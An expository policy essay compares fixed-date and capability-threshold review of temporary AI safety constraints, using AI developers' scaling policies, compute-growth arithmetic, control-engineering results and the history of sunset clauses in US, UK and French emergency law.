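# Reviewing temporary AI constraints by fixed date or by capability threshold

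## What a review cycle is and how it can fail

A review cycle is a process in which people who have adopted a temporary rule revisit it to decide whether to keep, change or drop it. Legislatures build review cycles into emergency laws, and AI developers build them into their policies for training and releasing models. Some reviews start on a fixed date, and others start when a measurement shows that the technology has changed.

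In spring 2020, the Scottish Parliament set an expiry date for most of its first package of pandemic measures. They would lapse on 30 September, about six months after taking effect, unless ministers extended them. Section 12 of the *Coronavirus (Scotland) Act 2020* required ministers to give the parliament their reasons for each extension and obtain its approval. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, timed its reviews mainly by how powerful a model had become. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company would reassess whether its safeguards were strong enough once a model was at least four times more powerful, on a measure called effective compute, than the last one it had fully tested.

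Interim constraints are limits on what an AI system may do, or on how its developer may train or release it, that people mean to reconsider as evidence and trust grow. Some apply to release. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons could not be released until defences against misuse and theft, or equally strong stopgaps, were in place. Others apply to training. The company would pause a training run if the model's capabilities came to match those of a model that needed a stronger security standard than the company had met. A developer may also instruct the model itself to accept correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it, even when it disagrees, during a period when nobody can check well whether its judgement deserves trust.

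### The parts of a review rule

Any review rule has four parts: what starts the review, who conducts it, how long it takes, and what happens if nobody decides.

Anthropic's 2025 policy left the decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer, who would share it with the board before going ahead with a release. The reviewers therefore had a stake in the commercial result. The OECD's *Reviewing the Stock of Regulation*, a guide for governments, says that departments can often review their own rules, but that the case for an arm's-length review is stronger when the field is more sensitive and the effects are larger.

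A review's deliberation time is the time from when the review falls due to when the decision takes effect. Anthropic aimed to finish testing a model and reach a decision within about a month.

The effect of a missed vote depends on the review rule. In Scotland, the measures ended unless they were renewed. Under the United Kingdom's *Coronavirus Act 2020*, ministers had to put a motion to the House of Commons every six months, but they had to end the temporary powers only if the Commons voted against it, and then within 21 days. Without a vote, the powers would have continued until the Act's general expiry date. *Legislating for Good Times and Bad* (Kamin 2017), a study of how the US Congress keeps its laws up to date, describes expiry as a "loud alarm" that makes inaction unpleasant so that legislators will act. Sometimes they still do not act. In 2013, automatic budget cuts that both American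 parties were supposed to find intolerable took effect, and they stayed largely in place for three years.

Letting a measure lapse by default, which is cautious for an emergency power, may be reckless for an AI safeguard. Ordinary law returns when an emergency power lapses, but a limit on an AI system can lapse without anyone having shown that the system is safe without it. A developer that copied the Scottish clause would therefore loosen its safeguards by doing nothing. Anthropic chose the opposite default in 2025. If its staff could not show that a model fell well short of the danger level, the company would act as though the model had reached it.

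Whether a review starts on a fixed date or at a capability threshold affects how much time reviewers have to deliberate. Anthropic once ran full assessments after three months' worth of improvements to a model, and in 2024 it lengthened the interval to six. It made the change because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter cycle had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

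### Dates, triggers and what the triggers measure

Calendar-based review falls due after a fixed period, whatever has happened. Its strictest form is the sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless legislators renew it. Capability-triggered review falls due when a measured quantity passes a set value. Combined review uses both triggers. For example, it may fall due after each fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months, whichever comes first. Reviewers may also hold an off-cycle review between scheduled dates if something important has changed.

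Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A compute threshold is the amount above which a rule applies or a review is due. Such thresholds appeal to rule-makers because developers can estimate a model's compute before training begins, and because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

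However, the same amount of computation produces more capable models each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) attributes this to gains in algorithmic efficiency, meaning performance per operation, and cites an estimate of about threefold a year. Effective compute is a measure that corrects for these gains. Under Anthropic's definition, effective compute has risen by a factor of K if a model performs on relevant tasks as well as the baseline model would have with K times the training computation. A developer that doubles both its training computation and the efficiency of its methods raises effective compute fourfold, though a count of operations would show only a doubling. In 2025 Anthropic still called measuring effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

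An evaluation is a test, or set of tests, of what a model can do or tends to do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites one as evidence of hacking ability, in which AI agents attempt a 32-step attack on a practice version of a corporate network. A capability threshold is a described ability, such as building working attacks on hardened software unaided, that calls for a decision or stronger safeguards once a model has it. Somebody has to use the test scores to argue that a model does or does not fit the description, and companies' descriptions differ. OpenAI's lower threshold for cyberattacks is defined by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's is defined by how much additional harm to expect from it. As Anterola and colleagues point out, a model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

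Anthropic's 2025 rule combined a threshold with a time interval. It required a full assessment after either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. Anthropic counted these improvements in months only because it had no metric for them, so it used time in place of a threshold that nobody yet knew how to define.

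Some review commitments are looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a promise by the chip maker NVIDIA to review risk assessments "periodically" and to repeat them if pre-defined thresholds are met, but the promise specifies neither the interval nor the threshold values. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) observes that prominent governance frameworks provide for change without specifying what information should trigger it. The paper defends open-ended standards because they leave regulators room to respond, but such standards also mean that outsiders cannot tell exactly when a review became overdue.

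### Drift and rushed relaxation

Drift happens when a constraint continues, or stops fitting its purpose, because nobody has made a new decision about it. Kamin uses "policy drift" similarly, for laws that stay the same while conditions change enough to justify updating them. Its causes in Congress include a crowded agenda and the many points at which a few legislators can block a bill.

A fixed compute threshold can drift, meaning that its effect changes while its text stays the same. Suppose a government controls training runs above a certain size because only models that large are dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Unless someone lowers the threshold, developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models below it. Drift can also make a rule too strict,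 as when a safeguard stays in force after better evidence has made it unnecessary.

Rushed relaxation is loosening a constraint before anyone has gathered and weighed the evidence for doing so. For example, a developer might limit a new model to vetted users until outside testers complete an eight-week attempt to break its filters, but open the model to the public in the third week, after a competitor releases something similar. Even if the filters turn out to be sound, this is a rushed relaxation because the developer made the decision before the testing was finished.

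Published policies give a partial view of how constraints loosen in practice. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks, and found that three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. On a strict reading, developers did not identify 70% of the weakenings in their own accounts of the revisions, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. An AI system did the first pass of the coding and Zhu individually adjudicated about a third of it, with no second human coder. A weakening may also rest on good evidence, so the figures do not show how many relaxations were rushed. They are relevant here because a developer can loosen a constraint by editing the document that contains it, without waiting for a date or a trigger to start a review.

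### How dates and triggers each go wrong

Setting a review date does not guarantee that the review will happen. For *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010), McCray, Oye and Petersen looked for US government programmes that revisit their own rules. They found six policy statements that promised review every two, three or five years, but could not confirm that any of these reviews had taken place. Reviews that do happen can become routine. When the House of Lords debated renewing a set of anti-terrorism powers in 2003, only four members spoke, including the minister proposing the renewal, according to Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020). New legislation can also override a limit on renewals. Scottish ministers extended their pandemic measures twice, up to the last date the law allowed, and then introduced a bill to prolong them further, while dropping provisions they no longer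 needed, according to *Coronavirus (Extension and Expiry) (Scotland) Bill* (2021), a briefing from SPICe, the Scottish Parliament's research service.

A fixed review date can also come too late or too early. If a dangerous ability appears in the second month of a six-month cycle, the scheduled review is four months away. If the date arrives before the testers have finished, the reviewers must either decide with incomplete results or postpone. If the constraint lapses by default, postponing the review lets it lapse.

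Triggers can fail by never firing. In May 2025 Anthropic listed cyber operations as an ability that might need stronger safeguards, but left the threshold for a later version of its policy. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the category, and Anterola and colleagues note that evaluation continues with no policy commitment to strengthen safeguards in response to a result. A trigger may also track the wrong quantity. Developers can often improve the performance of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, by using more computation when the model is in use. A count of training computation doesn't include that gain.

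A capability trigger also needs a schedule for measuring capabilities, and a vague schedule makes the trigger vague. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, objected that the company had promised only to check "routinely" whether its conditions for a full assessment had been met, and argued for a full assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy disputed the criticism, but the need for a clear schedule holds whoever was right.

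People can also ignore a trigger that works. In 2003 Congress required the trustees of Medicare, the US health programme mainly for older people, to check each year whether general revenue would cover 45% or more of its costs within the next several years. Two such findings in a row set off a formal warning, which required the president to propose legislation. Kamin reports that the warning was issued every year from 2007 to 2013 and that no direct legislative action followed. He also thinks critics were right to call the 45% figure close to meaningless, which must have made the warning easier to ignore.

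A capability trigger tends to fire at an awkward time, when the developer has just built something better than anything it had before and each week of review delays the release. Anterola and colleagues argue that if one company adopts weaker trigger conditions, its competitors come under pressure to match them. Anthropic gives a similar reason in its 2026 policy for declining to commit alone to the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry: the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. A calendar date isn't tied to a product launch, although the two may fall close together.

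Combining fixed dates with capability thresholds does not remove these difficulties. Adding a date limits the time between reviews, but it also means more reviews, so the same staff have less time for each.

A review held on time can therefore still fail. McCray and colleagues counted a programme as adaptive only if its managers had committed in advance to reconsider the policy from scratch and had organised efforts to gather new facts for that purpose. They rejected some candidates for "changing without learning" and others for "learning without changing", which resemble rushed relaxation and drift respectively. By the same standard, a review of an AI constraint, whether triggered by a date or a threshold, succeeds if somebody decides on the constraint anew and has the time and evidence to decide well before loosening it.

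## How the two timing rules behave in theory

Suppose effective compute grows by the same factor, g, every year. If reviewers meet every T months, compute grows by a factor of g^(T/12) between meetings, so the amount of growth between reviews depends on g. If they meet only when compute has grown by a factor of k, the growth between reviews is fixed and the wait depends on g. That wait is 12 × ln k / ln g months, where ln is the natural logarithm.

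A footnote in Anthropic's 2026 policy gives an example of two growth rates. If developers use three times as much training computation each year and make their methods three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold a year. If AI progress then doubles in speed, two years of growth fit into one, and effective compute grows about 81-fold a year. Anthropic uses the example to explain one of its capability thresholds, a "dramatic acceleration" of progress that AI itself has probably helped to cause. The table applies these illustrative rates to two dates and to triggers at two-, four- and sixfold growth, which AI companies have written into their policies.

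| Review rule | Months between reviews at 9-fold growth a year | Growth between reviews | Months between reviews at 81-fold growth a year | Growth between reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger at 2-fold growth | 3.8 | 2-fold | 1.9 | 2-fold |
| Trigger at 4-fold growth | 7.6 | 4-fold | 3.8 | 4-fold |
| Trigger at 6-fold growth | 9.8 | 6-fold | 4.9 | 6-fold |
| Every six months | 6 | 3-fold | 6 | 9-fold |
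| Every year | 12 | 9-fold | 12 | 81-fold |

When progress doubles in speed, capability triggers fire twice as often, while the growth factor between dated reviews is squared. At the slower rate, effective compute grows only threefold in six months, so a six-month date is stricter than a fourfold trigger. The two rules coincide when effective compute grows 16-fold a year, with the date coming first if growth is slower and the trigger if it is faster.

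A trigger can also leave very long gaps between reviews. If growth slowed to twofold a year, a fourfold trigger would fire every two years. At 20% a year it would fire about every seven and a half years, and if growth stopped it would never fire.

If growth were constant and known, the choice of rule would hardly matter, because a company could calculate when its trigger would fire and set that date in advance. The rules differ in practice because growth is hard to predict. If growth is ninefold in one year and 81-fold in the next, a trigger that fires at each fourfold increase produces between four and five reviews over the two years. The same number of reviews at fixed intervals would be about five months apart, with 2.5-fold growth between them in the slow year and 6.4-fold growth in the fast one. Reviewers would do the same amount of work under either rule, but fixed dates would put too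 much of it in the slow year.

### The time reviewers need

These figures cover only the period before a review falls due. If deliberation takes L months and developers keep building meanwhile, effective compute grows by a further factor of g^(L/12) before the decision takes effect, whichever rule started the review. During a one-month review, compute grows 1.2-fold at the slower rate and 1.4-fold at the faster one. During a three-month review, it grows 1.7-fold at the slower rate and threefold at the faster one.

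When reviews take three months, a fourfold trigger allows more than fourfold growth in effective compute. Between the start of one review and the decision that ends the next, effective compute grows about sevenfold at the slower rate and 12-fold at the faster one. With a six-month date, it grows about fivefold and 27-fold, respectively. A developer can avoid the extra exposure by holding the new model back until the reviewers have decided, but this delays the release.

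Deliberation time also limits how sensitive a trigger can usefully be. A new review falls due before the last one has finished whenever g^(L/12) is larger than k, meaning that the technology grows by more than the trigger factor during one review. With a twofold trigger and ninefold annual growth, a single team that needs three months per review is busy about 80% of the time. At 81-fold growth, more than six reviews fall due in a year, but the team can finish only four. With a fourfold trigger, the same team could keep up until growth reached 256-fold a year, or 16-fold if each review took six months.

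A company with such a backlog could pause development or hire a second team. It could also cut each review short, which makes it more likely to loosen a constraint too hastily. Or the team could start each review as soon as it finished the last, covering everything that had happened since. That would amount to calendar-based review every three months, with threefold growth between reviews, at 81-fold growth, instead of the intended twofold.

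Dated reviews don't pile up in this way so long as the interval is longer than the deliberation time, but they can still become shallow. A team that has six months to examine a threefold advance, and later the same six months for a ninefold one, will probably have to leave something out. L is constant in the formulas, but larger changes are likely to take longer to assess.

### What control engineers found

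Designers of control systems face a similar choice. A controller measures a machine and corrects it, and the designer must decide when. Periodic controllers act at regular intervals, while event-based controllers act when the machine strays past a limit.

Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, compared the two rules on a system with a single variable, which random disturbances push away from a target of zero. Their event-based controller watches the variable constantly and resets it to zero when it reaches a distance d from the target. They measured performance by variance, the average squared distance from the target, and chose d so that the event-based and periodic controllers made the same number of corrections on average.

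In the simplest version, the disturbances add one unit of variance per unit of time. The event-based controller then acts every d² units of time on average and leaves a variance of d²/6. A periodic controller that acts every h units of time leaves a variance of h × (3 + √3)/6. When both act equally often on average (d² = h), the periodic controller's variance is about 4.7 times as large. Part of this difference arises because the periodic controller applies a steady force between measurements, while the event-based controller uses instant resets. When both use instant resets, the ratio is three, so most of the gain comes from the timing. The gain is larger for unstable systems, in which deviations grow on their own, when corrections are far apart.

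For AI, the variable is the gap between the interim constraint and the one appropriate for the current system. Reviewers who meet on fixed dates will sometimes find almost no gap and sometimes one that has existed for months. Reviewers who meet when the gap is wide waste fewer meetings. However, this comparison overstates the advantage of triggers, because a controller's reset closes the gap completely and at once, while a review may close it slowly and only in part.

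The result also depends on measuring the variable accurately at all times. The event-based controller makes few corrections but measures continuously, and Åström and Bernhardsson counted only the corrections. They showed that frequent checks can replace continuous measurement if the time between checks is much shorter than the average time between corrections. For an AI developer, that would mean running quick tests often and doing the full review only when they show a large change. If only the full review is informative, the developer would have to repeat it often to know when the threshold had been crossed, so a trigger would save no work.

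Later work has narrowed the advantage. Henningsson and Cervin (2006), in *Event-Based Control over Networks*, pointed out that the 1999 scheme allows corrections to fall arbitrarily close together, so no network could guarantee to carry its messages. They imposed a minimum gap between corrections and compared the result with a periodic controller that used that gap as its fixed interval. The event-based controller had about 20% less variance and went about 60% longer between corrections on average. Its advantage shrank when the system diverged quickly, the opposite of what Åström and Bernhardsson had found without a minimum gap. When disturbances were much stronger than the designer had planned for, the controller made each correction almost as soon as the gap allowed and so became nearly periodic, much like a review team with a backlog.

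Delay reduces the value of information that an event-based rule provides and a periodic rule does not. When an alarm goes off the moment a variable reaches its limit, the controller can infer the variable's value from the timing alone. *Time-triggering versus event-triggering control over communication channels* (Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues, 2017) calculates how long that information stays useful in an unstable system. It becomes worthless once the delay reaches the inverse of the system's entropy rate, which for a single variable is the time an uncorrected error takes to double. Effective compute doubles in 3.8 months at the slower of Anthropic's rates and in 1.9 months at the faster one, so a three-month review is a long delay on this scale. The parallel is loose because the calculation assumes a perfectly accurate sensor and no disturbances. A long delay also does not make the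 periodic scheme better, since the communication it needed kept rising as delays lengthened, while the amount the event-based scheme needed levelled off.

Triggers perform worse than fixed schedules in some settings with many participants. Meister, Aurzada and colleagues (2023), in *Time- versus event-triggered consensus of a single-integrator multi-agent system*, studied a group of agents trying to stay in agreement, each of which sends a message when its own state has moved far enough. Beyond a certain number of agents, a fixed schedule did better at the same average rate of messages, even with no delays or lost messages. Meister, Dürr and Allgöwer (2022), in *Shared Network Effects in Time- versus Event-Triggered Consensus*, found that delays and losses on a busy shared network can also make the event-based scheme perform worse. Several AI developers that use the same few outside testers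 might have a similar problem if their triggers fired together, whereas fixed dates would let the testers spread the work out.

### When the measure is wrong

*Robustifying Event-Triggered Control to Measurement Noise* (2022) observes that most of this work on continuous-time systems assumes perfect information about the system's state or output. A badly designed rule can fire infinitely often in a finite time, which makes it useless in practice.

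Event-based control can still work well when measurements contain random error. Nishida and Okano (2026), in *Linear Quadratic Control With Event-Based Control Actions*, studied a controller that filters noisy readings to estimate the true state. It plans a few steps ahead to choose when and how strongly to act, with a fixed penalty for each action. They proved that it does no worse than the best periodic controller with a given interval, and strictly better under additional conditions. The proof assumes that the errors average out to zero and that the designer knows their typical size, so a filter can separate much of the noise from real changes in the state.

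In the growth model, suppose a test may overstate or understate growth by a factor of up to 1.5. A review triggered by a fourfold reading could then start when true growth is anywhere from about 2.7-fold to sixfold. If developers test often and act on the first high reading, the review will tend to start early, and reviewers will waste some time.

A consistent understatement is more dangerous, because averaging doesn't remove it. Suppose a company counts only training computation, which grows threefold a year in Anthropic's example, and ignores the equal gain from better methods. Its fourfold trigger will fire after 15 months instead of 7.6, and effective compute will have grown 16-fold by the time it fires. The worst case is a test on which models already score close to the maximum. Measured growth is then close to zero, however much the models improve, so the trigger may never fire, in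 which case it does no more to prevent drift than having no review.

A measure that lags behind the technology has the same effect as a longer deliberation time. If developers need three months to build and run a test for a new ability, the technology grows by a factor of g^(3/12) before anyone knows that a review is due.

Noise and lag are unintentional, but a developer that runs its own tests may also want a particular result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which considers when outside evaluators should examine a developer's internal systems, describes weaknesses in both rules. Under an event-based rule, the developer has to tell the evaluators that the event has occurred, and the two may disagree about whether it warrants a new review or how broad the review should be. A predictable schedule gives the developer time to curate documents or influence how its staff behave.

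Evidence from outside AI suggests that people exploit schedules. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) compared ways of inspecting market vendors. When inspectors came often and at predictable times, vendors hid violations about 3.5 times as often as under any other combination of frequency and predictability, because frequent visits gave them more chances to learn the pattern. Using a capability threshold instead of a fixed date would not necessarily remove this problem, since an AI developer decides when to train its models and may know better than its reviewers when they will reach the next threshold.

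Economists have studied when inspections should be predictable. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020), a regulator can pay to learn the quality of a firm that cares about its reputation. Periodic reviews are best if the regulator mainly wants the information, but if it mainly wants to keep the firm working hard, inspections should come at random, with the same chance at every moment. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball, 2023) gives a related result for a worker whose project ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. Periodic inspections are best if effort mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and random ones are best if it mainly delays breakdowns.

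Maintaining a safeguard seems more like delaying a breakdown than gathering information, which is a reason to add unannounced checks on whether developers are keeping to a constraint. Deciding whether the constraint is still the right one mostly involves gathering information, so periodic review still makes sense for that decision.

### What temporary laws buy

The control models rest on the assumption that an intervention improves matters. Legal scholars have asked whether making people decide again leads to better decisions. Alexander Hamilton was an early defender of the idea, in his support for the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. He argued that legislators would have to reconsider the need for an army at least every two years and vote on it in front of their constituents, and that the opposition would have a regular chance to raise the alarm.

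Gersen (2007) turned this into a general theory in *Temporary Legislation*. A law that expires splits one decision into stages, and legislators know at least as much at the second stage as they did at the first. The more likely the first decision was to be wrong, the more valuable the second stage is. Gersen adds that people tend to overestimate newly recognised risks, and that a temporary law lets legislators respond without committing themselves while alarm is greatest. Lobbyists are also more honest when they expect another stage, because legislators can punish them then for concealing information.

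All three benefits apply to AI constraints to some extent. Companies and governments adopt these constraints under great uncertainty, often soon after discovering a risk, and developers know more about their models than outside reviewers do. The last benefit depends on the parties meeting again. A fixed date makes that likely, but a developer whose review depends on a capability threshold might reasonably hope that the review will never be triggered.

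Gersen acknowledges that if a temporary law was the right decision, legislators have to pass it again for little gain, and its opponents get an easy opportunity to end it. A temporary law does not necessarily take more total effort than a permanent one, because few people will fight to repeal something that is about to expire. But this could be a drawback for an AI constraint, because people who think it needs changing may wait for the scheduled date instead of pressing for an earlier review.

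An expiry date can also distort the evidence legislators receive. Companies may rush to claim a temporary tax benefit and put off an expensive change that a temporary rule requires. Legislators who judge the law by these reactions will tend to extend the benefit when they should let it end, and to drop the rule when they should keep it. A developer that expects a constraint to lapse in six months has a similar reason not to spend heavily on compliance.

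Better evidence also doesn't help if nobody uses it. Gersen cites an American tax credit for hiring certain workers, which Congress extended and then made permanent despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. Congress did let other tax provisions expire, including one for legal services that employers provided to their staff.

Gersen compares temporary laws with venture capital, in which investors release money in stages. Investors can tie each stage to a milestone, so they may learn something more specific than legislators learn from the passing of a date. But Gersen suspects that legislators would find milestones harder to specify in advance. A capability threshold is a milestone, so reviewers may learn something more specific from it than from a date, but it may also be hard to specify in advance.

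### Whichever comes first

A constraint may need review because the technology has changed or because people have learned more about it. A trigger based on effective compute responds only to changes in the technology. Suppose a developer restricts a model to vetted users, and over the next eight months outside testers find that its filters work far better or far worse than expected. Reviewers would have good reason to reconsider the restriction even if effective compute had hardly changed, but only a fixed date would trigger a review.

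A fixed date doesn't respond to a sudden acceleration. Holding a review at a fixed date or a capability trigger, whichever comes first, covers both a sudden acceleration and a failed trigger. With a six-month date and a fourfold trigger, reviewers meet every six months if effective compute grows ninefold a year, and every 3.8 months if it grows 81-fold. If the trigger works, effective compute never grows more than fourfold between reviews. If it fails completely, reviewers still meet after six months, when compute will have grown threefold at the slower rate and ninefold at the faster one.

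This protection requires few extra reviews in the model. If the six-month clock restarts after every review, a combined rule requires two reviews a year at the slower rate, compared with about 1.6 for the trigger alone. At the faster rate, the date never prompts a review because the trigger always comes first. However, the combined rule does not address the backlog that a sensitive trigger can cause.

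Holding a review at the fixed date or the capability threshold, whichever comes first, guards against drift but does little to prevent rushed relaxation. It could make rushed relaxation more likely by bringing reviewers together before the evidence is ready. The rule is sensible for starting a review, but a constraint should not be loosened until the evidence is complete.

Reviewers could instead set each date according to how fast things are changing. Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, proposes a formula for companies that track changes in regulation. The interval between reviews shortens as changes become more frequent, important or uncertain, or as more comes to depend on the rule. Nobody has tested the formula in the field. A similar formula for AI capabilities would rely on a forecast. If reviewers expected effective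 compute to grow ninefold a year and set the next review 7.6 months ahead, but progress then doubled in speed, effective compute would grow 16-fold before they met. A capability trigger would therefore still be useful as a backstop.

A company cannot use this arithmetic to choose k and T. It treats every fourfold rise as equally important, but a model might become able to help build a weapon during a twofold rise, or go through several fourfold rises without gaining any dangerous ability. Variance is also a poor guide, because it counts deviations in either direction as equally bad. A constraint that is slightly too strict can have very different consequences from one that is slightly too loose, and people will disagree about how to weigh them.

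The models also don't account for how well reviewers use their time. L is only a number of months, so three months spent looking for reasons to approve a release count the same as three months spent looking for faults. Gersen had only scattered cases as evidence on this question. American legislators sometimes debated a renewal as intensely as a permanent law, and at other times changed only the expiry date.

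## What fixed renewal dates did in emergency law

Gersen argued that an end date gives legislators a chance to decide again with better information. Emergency law has the longest record of whether they take that chance. According to Prospect, every British act from 1689 onwards that suspended habeas corpus, the protection against unlawful detention, had an expiry date, and until 1777 these acts lasted five months on average. More recent emergency powers have tended to last longer.

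| Power | Interval | Who decides | If nobody acts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national emergencies: renewal | One year | The president | The emergency ends | 47 in force in June 2026, the oldest from 1979 |
| US national emergencies: review | Six months | Each house of Congress | The emergency continues | Two committee reviews in 1980, then none on record until 2005–06 |
| UK Coronavirus Act 2020 | Six months, with a two-year limit | House of Commons | The powers continue to the limit | Three renewals, then expiry in March 2022 |
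| UK Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005 | One year | Parliament | The powers end | Renewal every year until a new law replaced it in 2011 |
| French state of emergency, 2015–17 | 12 days, then a few months at a time | Parliament | The emergency ends | Six extensions, after which some powers became permanent |
| Canada's Anti-terrorism Act: investigative powers | About five years | Both houses of Parliament | The powers end | Lapse in March 2007 |

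### The National Emergencies Act

When a US president declares a national emergency, more than 130 legal powers become available. Until the 1970s these declarations could last indefinitely. A Senate committee then found four outdated emergencies still in force, including one from 1950 that the government was using to fight the war in Vietnam. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and every six months each house of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending it.

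Presidents have mostly used the annual date to renew emergencies. A count of the status notes in the Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) gives 47 in force in late June 2026. Of these, 24 were more than ten years old and 12 were more than twenty. The oldest, which Jimmy Carter declared in November 1979 during the Iran hostage crisis, has had 46 annual renewals. Several other entries show neither a renewal nor a clear ending, so other counts may differ slightly.

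A president can renew an emergency with little explanation. In January 2025 Donald Trump declared an energy emergency on the ground that the country produced too little energy. According to Diamond's *One Emergency After Another* (2026), he extended it a year later without giving further reasons. Diamond, a lawyer who argues for stricter limits on emergency powers, points out that the administration was blocking wind projects that would have added to the supply.

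Some emergencies lasted a long time because presidents intended them to, not because of neglect. *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein* (2024), testimony to a Senate committee by a Brennan Center lawyer who favours reform, counts 79 declarations up to May 2024. Presidents issued 72 of them wholly or mainly to impose economic sanctions, which they often meant to keep for a long time. They ended most of the other emergencies, or let them expire, once the threat had passed. The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* suggests that if Congress is content for an emergency to last 40 years, it may just want the president to have the power, and should grant it without the word "emergency".

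The emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a clearer case of drift. Yearly renewals kept the declaration formally up to date while its purpose changed. George W. Bush used it to call up reservists for the Iraq War, and in 2017 Trump used it to address a chronic shortage of air force pilots. Goitein observes that neither the war nor the shortage had anything to do with the attacks.

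Congress mostly ignored its own six-month review date. The Congressional Research Service's report *National Emergencies Act* (2025) describes two reviews in 1980, when the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whose chair had helped to design the law, considered the Iran emergency and decided against ending it. The researchers found no public record of another such meeting until the Congress of 2005–06, when a House member introduced a resolution to end an emergency. By Goitein's count, Congress should have met more than 90 times by 2024. Both houses have treated voting at the six-month date as optional.

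In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down the procedure that let Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement, which gave Congress less reason to review emergencies. Since then, a president has been able to veto a resolution to end an emergency, and Congress has needed two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. In 2019, Congress voted twice to end Trump's emergency at the southern border and failed both times to override his veto. But the ruling can't explain why Congress let at least four six-month review dates pass between its last review in 1980 and the ruling, when it still believed it could end an emergency alone.

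By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and Congress had acted on 13 of them to some degree. Only one became law, ending the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023. Joe Biden had already promised to end that emergency in May, so the resolution ended it about a month sooner.

The Act's six-month date for congressional review and annual date for presidential renewal apply to the same emergencies, so their effects can be roughly compared. The six-month date came twice as often but had far less effect, probably because nothing happens when Congress misses it. A president who misses the annual date loses the emergency powers. This happened by accident in 2018, when a late renewal notice left one of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months. The comparison is imperfect because a president can renew with a signature, while a congressional review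 takes the time of many people with other work. Still, it suggests that a short interval achieves little if missing the date has no consequences.

### The Coronavirus Act

The UK Parliament passed the *Coronavirus Act 2020* in about four days. Most of its powers would expire after two years, although ministers could end them sooner or, with Parliament's agreement, extend them by six months at a time. Ministers had to report every two months on which powers were active and state that this was appropriate, but the Act set no criteria for judging that. The Commons voted every six months on whether the temporary powers "should not yet expire".

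The Commons approved the first renewal on 30 September 2020 by 330 votes to 24, after a debate limited to 90 minutes. It approved the second on 25 March 2021 by 484 votes to 76, and the third in October 2021 without a recorded vote. Most of the remaining powers expired in March 2022.

The terms of the vote favoured renewal. Members had to accept or reject the temporary powers as a package, so anyone who wanted to remove one power had to vote against all of them, including measures to support the health service. The House of Lords had no formal part in the decision. The powers would also have continued if no vote had been held.

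The votes also did not cover the restrictions that affected people most. Ministers imposed the lockdowns in England mainly through regulations under a public health law from 1984, which had no sunset clause. They could instead have used the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which had the strictest time limits available. Under that act, Parliament must approve emergency regulations within seven days, and the regulations expire after 30 days.

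The renewal dates still had some effect. In March 2021, as the second vote approached, ministers announced that they would end 12 of the Act's provisions. In the autumn they dropped more, including powers to detain potentially infectious people. They might have ended these provisions anyway as the pandemic eased, and the two-monthly reports may have contributed. But a minister asking for a renewal has a reason to show that the remaining powers are necessary.

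The first vote also gave members leverage over rules that had no renewal date. Under pressure from his own party, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, promised that day that, wherever possible, the Commons would vote on significant national restrictions before they took effect. The result of 330 to 24 doesn't reflect this concession. Vote counts only partly measure what a renewal date achieves, because some of the bargaining happens before the vote.

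### Terrorism powers that stayed and powers that lapsed

Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005 allowed ministers to place terrorism suspects under control orders, which could restrict their movements and contacts without a criminal conviction. Parliament had to renew the Act every year. According to Prospect, only 13 members of the Commons attended the first renewal debate, in 2006. Parliament renewed the powers each year until December 2011, when it replaced them with a milder version.

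The replacement law needed renewal only every five years. When its powers came up for renewal, the Commons committee responsible spent 32 minutes on them, according to the legal researcher Molloy (2020). The longer interval did not lead to more deliberation here, which suggests that frequency was not the reason legislators had given the annual debates little attention, though one debate can't settle the matter.

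The French state of emergency began in November 2015, after the terrorist attacks in Paris, and was due to last 12 days. Parliament extended it six times, partly in response to new events, and it ended in late 2017. On 14 July 2016 President François Hollande said the emergency would end later that month. That evening an attacker drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, and within days parliament extended the emergency by six months.

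Just before France's state of emergency expired, parliament made several emergency powers permanent, including powers to restrict people's movements without a warrant and to close places of worship. In a law-journal post, *Permanent Emergency*, Johnson (2026) argues that the emergency therefore ended in form but not in substance. Israel, by contrast, has kept its state of emergency in force since 1948 by renewing it regularly. Both countries made formal decisions, so neither is a case of drift in the narrow sense. But counting how many emergencies end on time would make France look more successful than it was.

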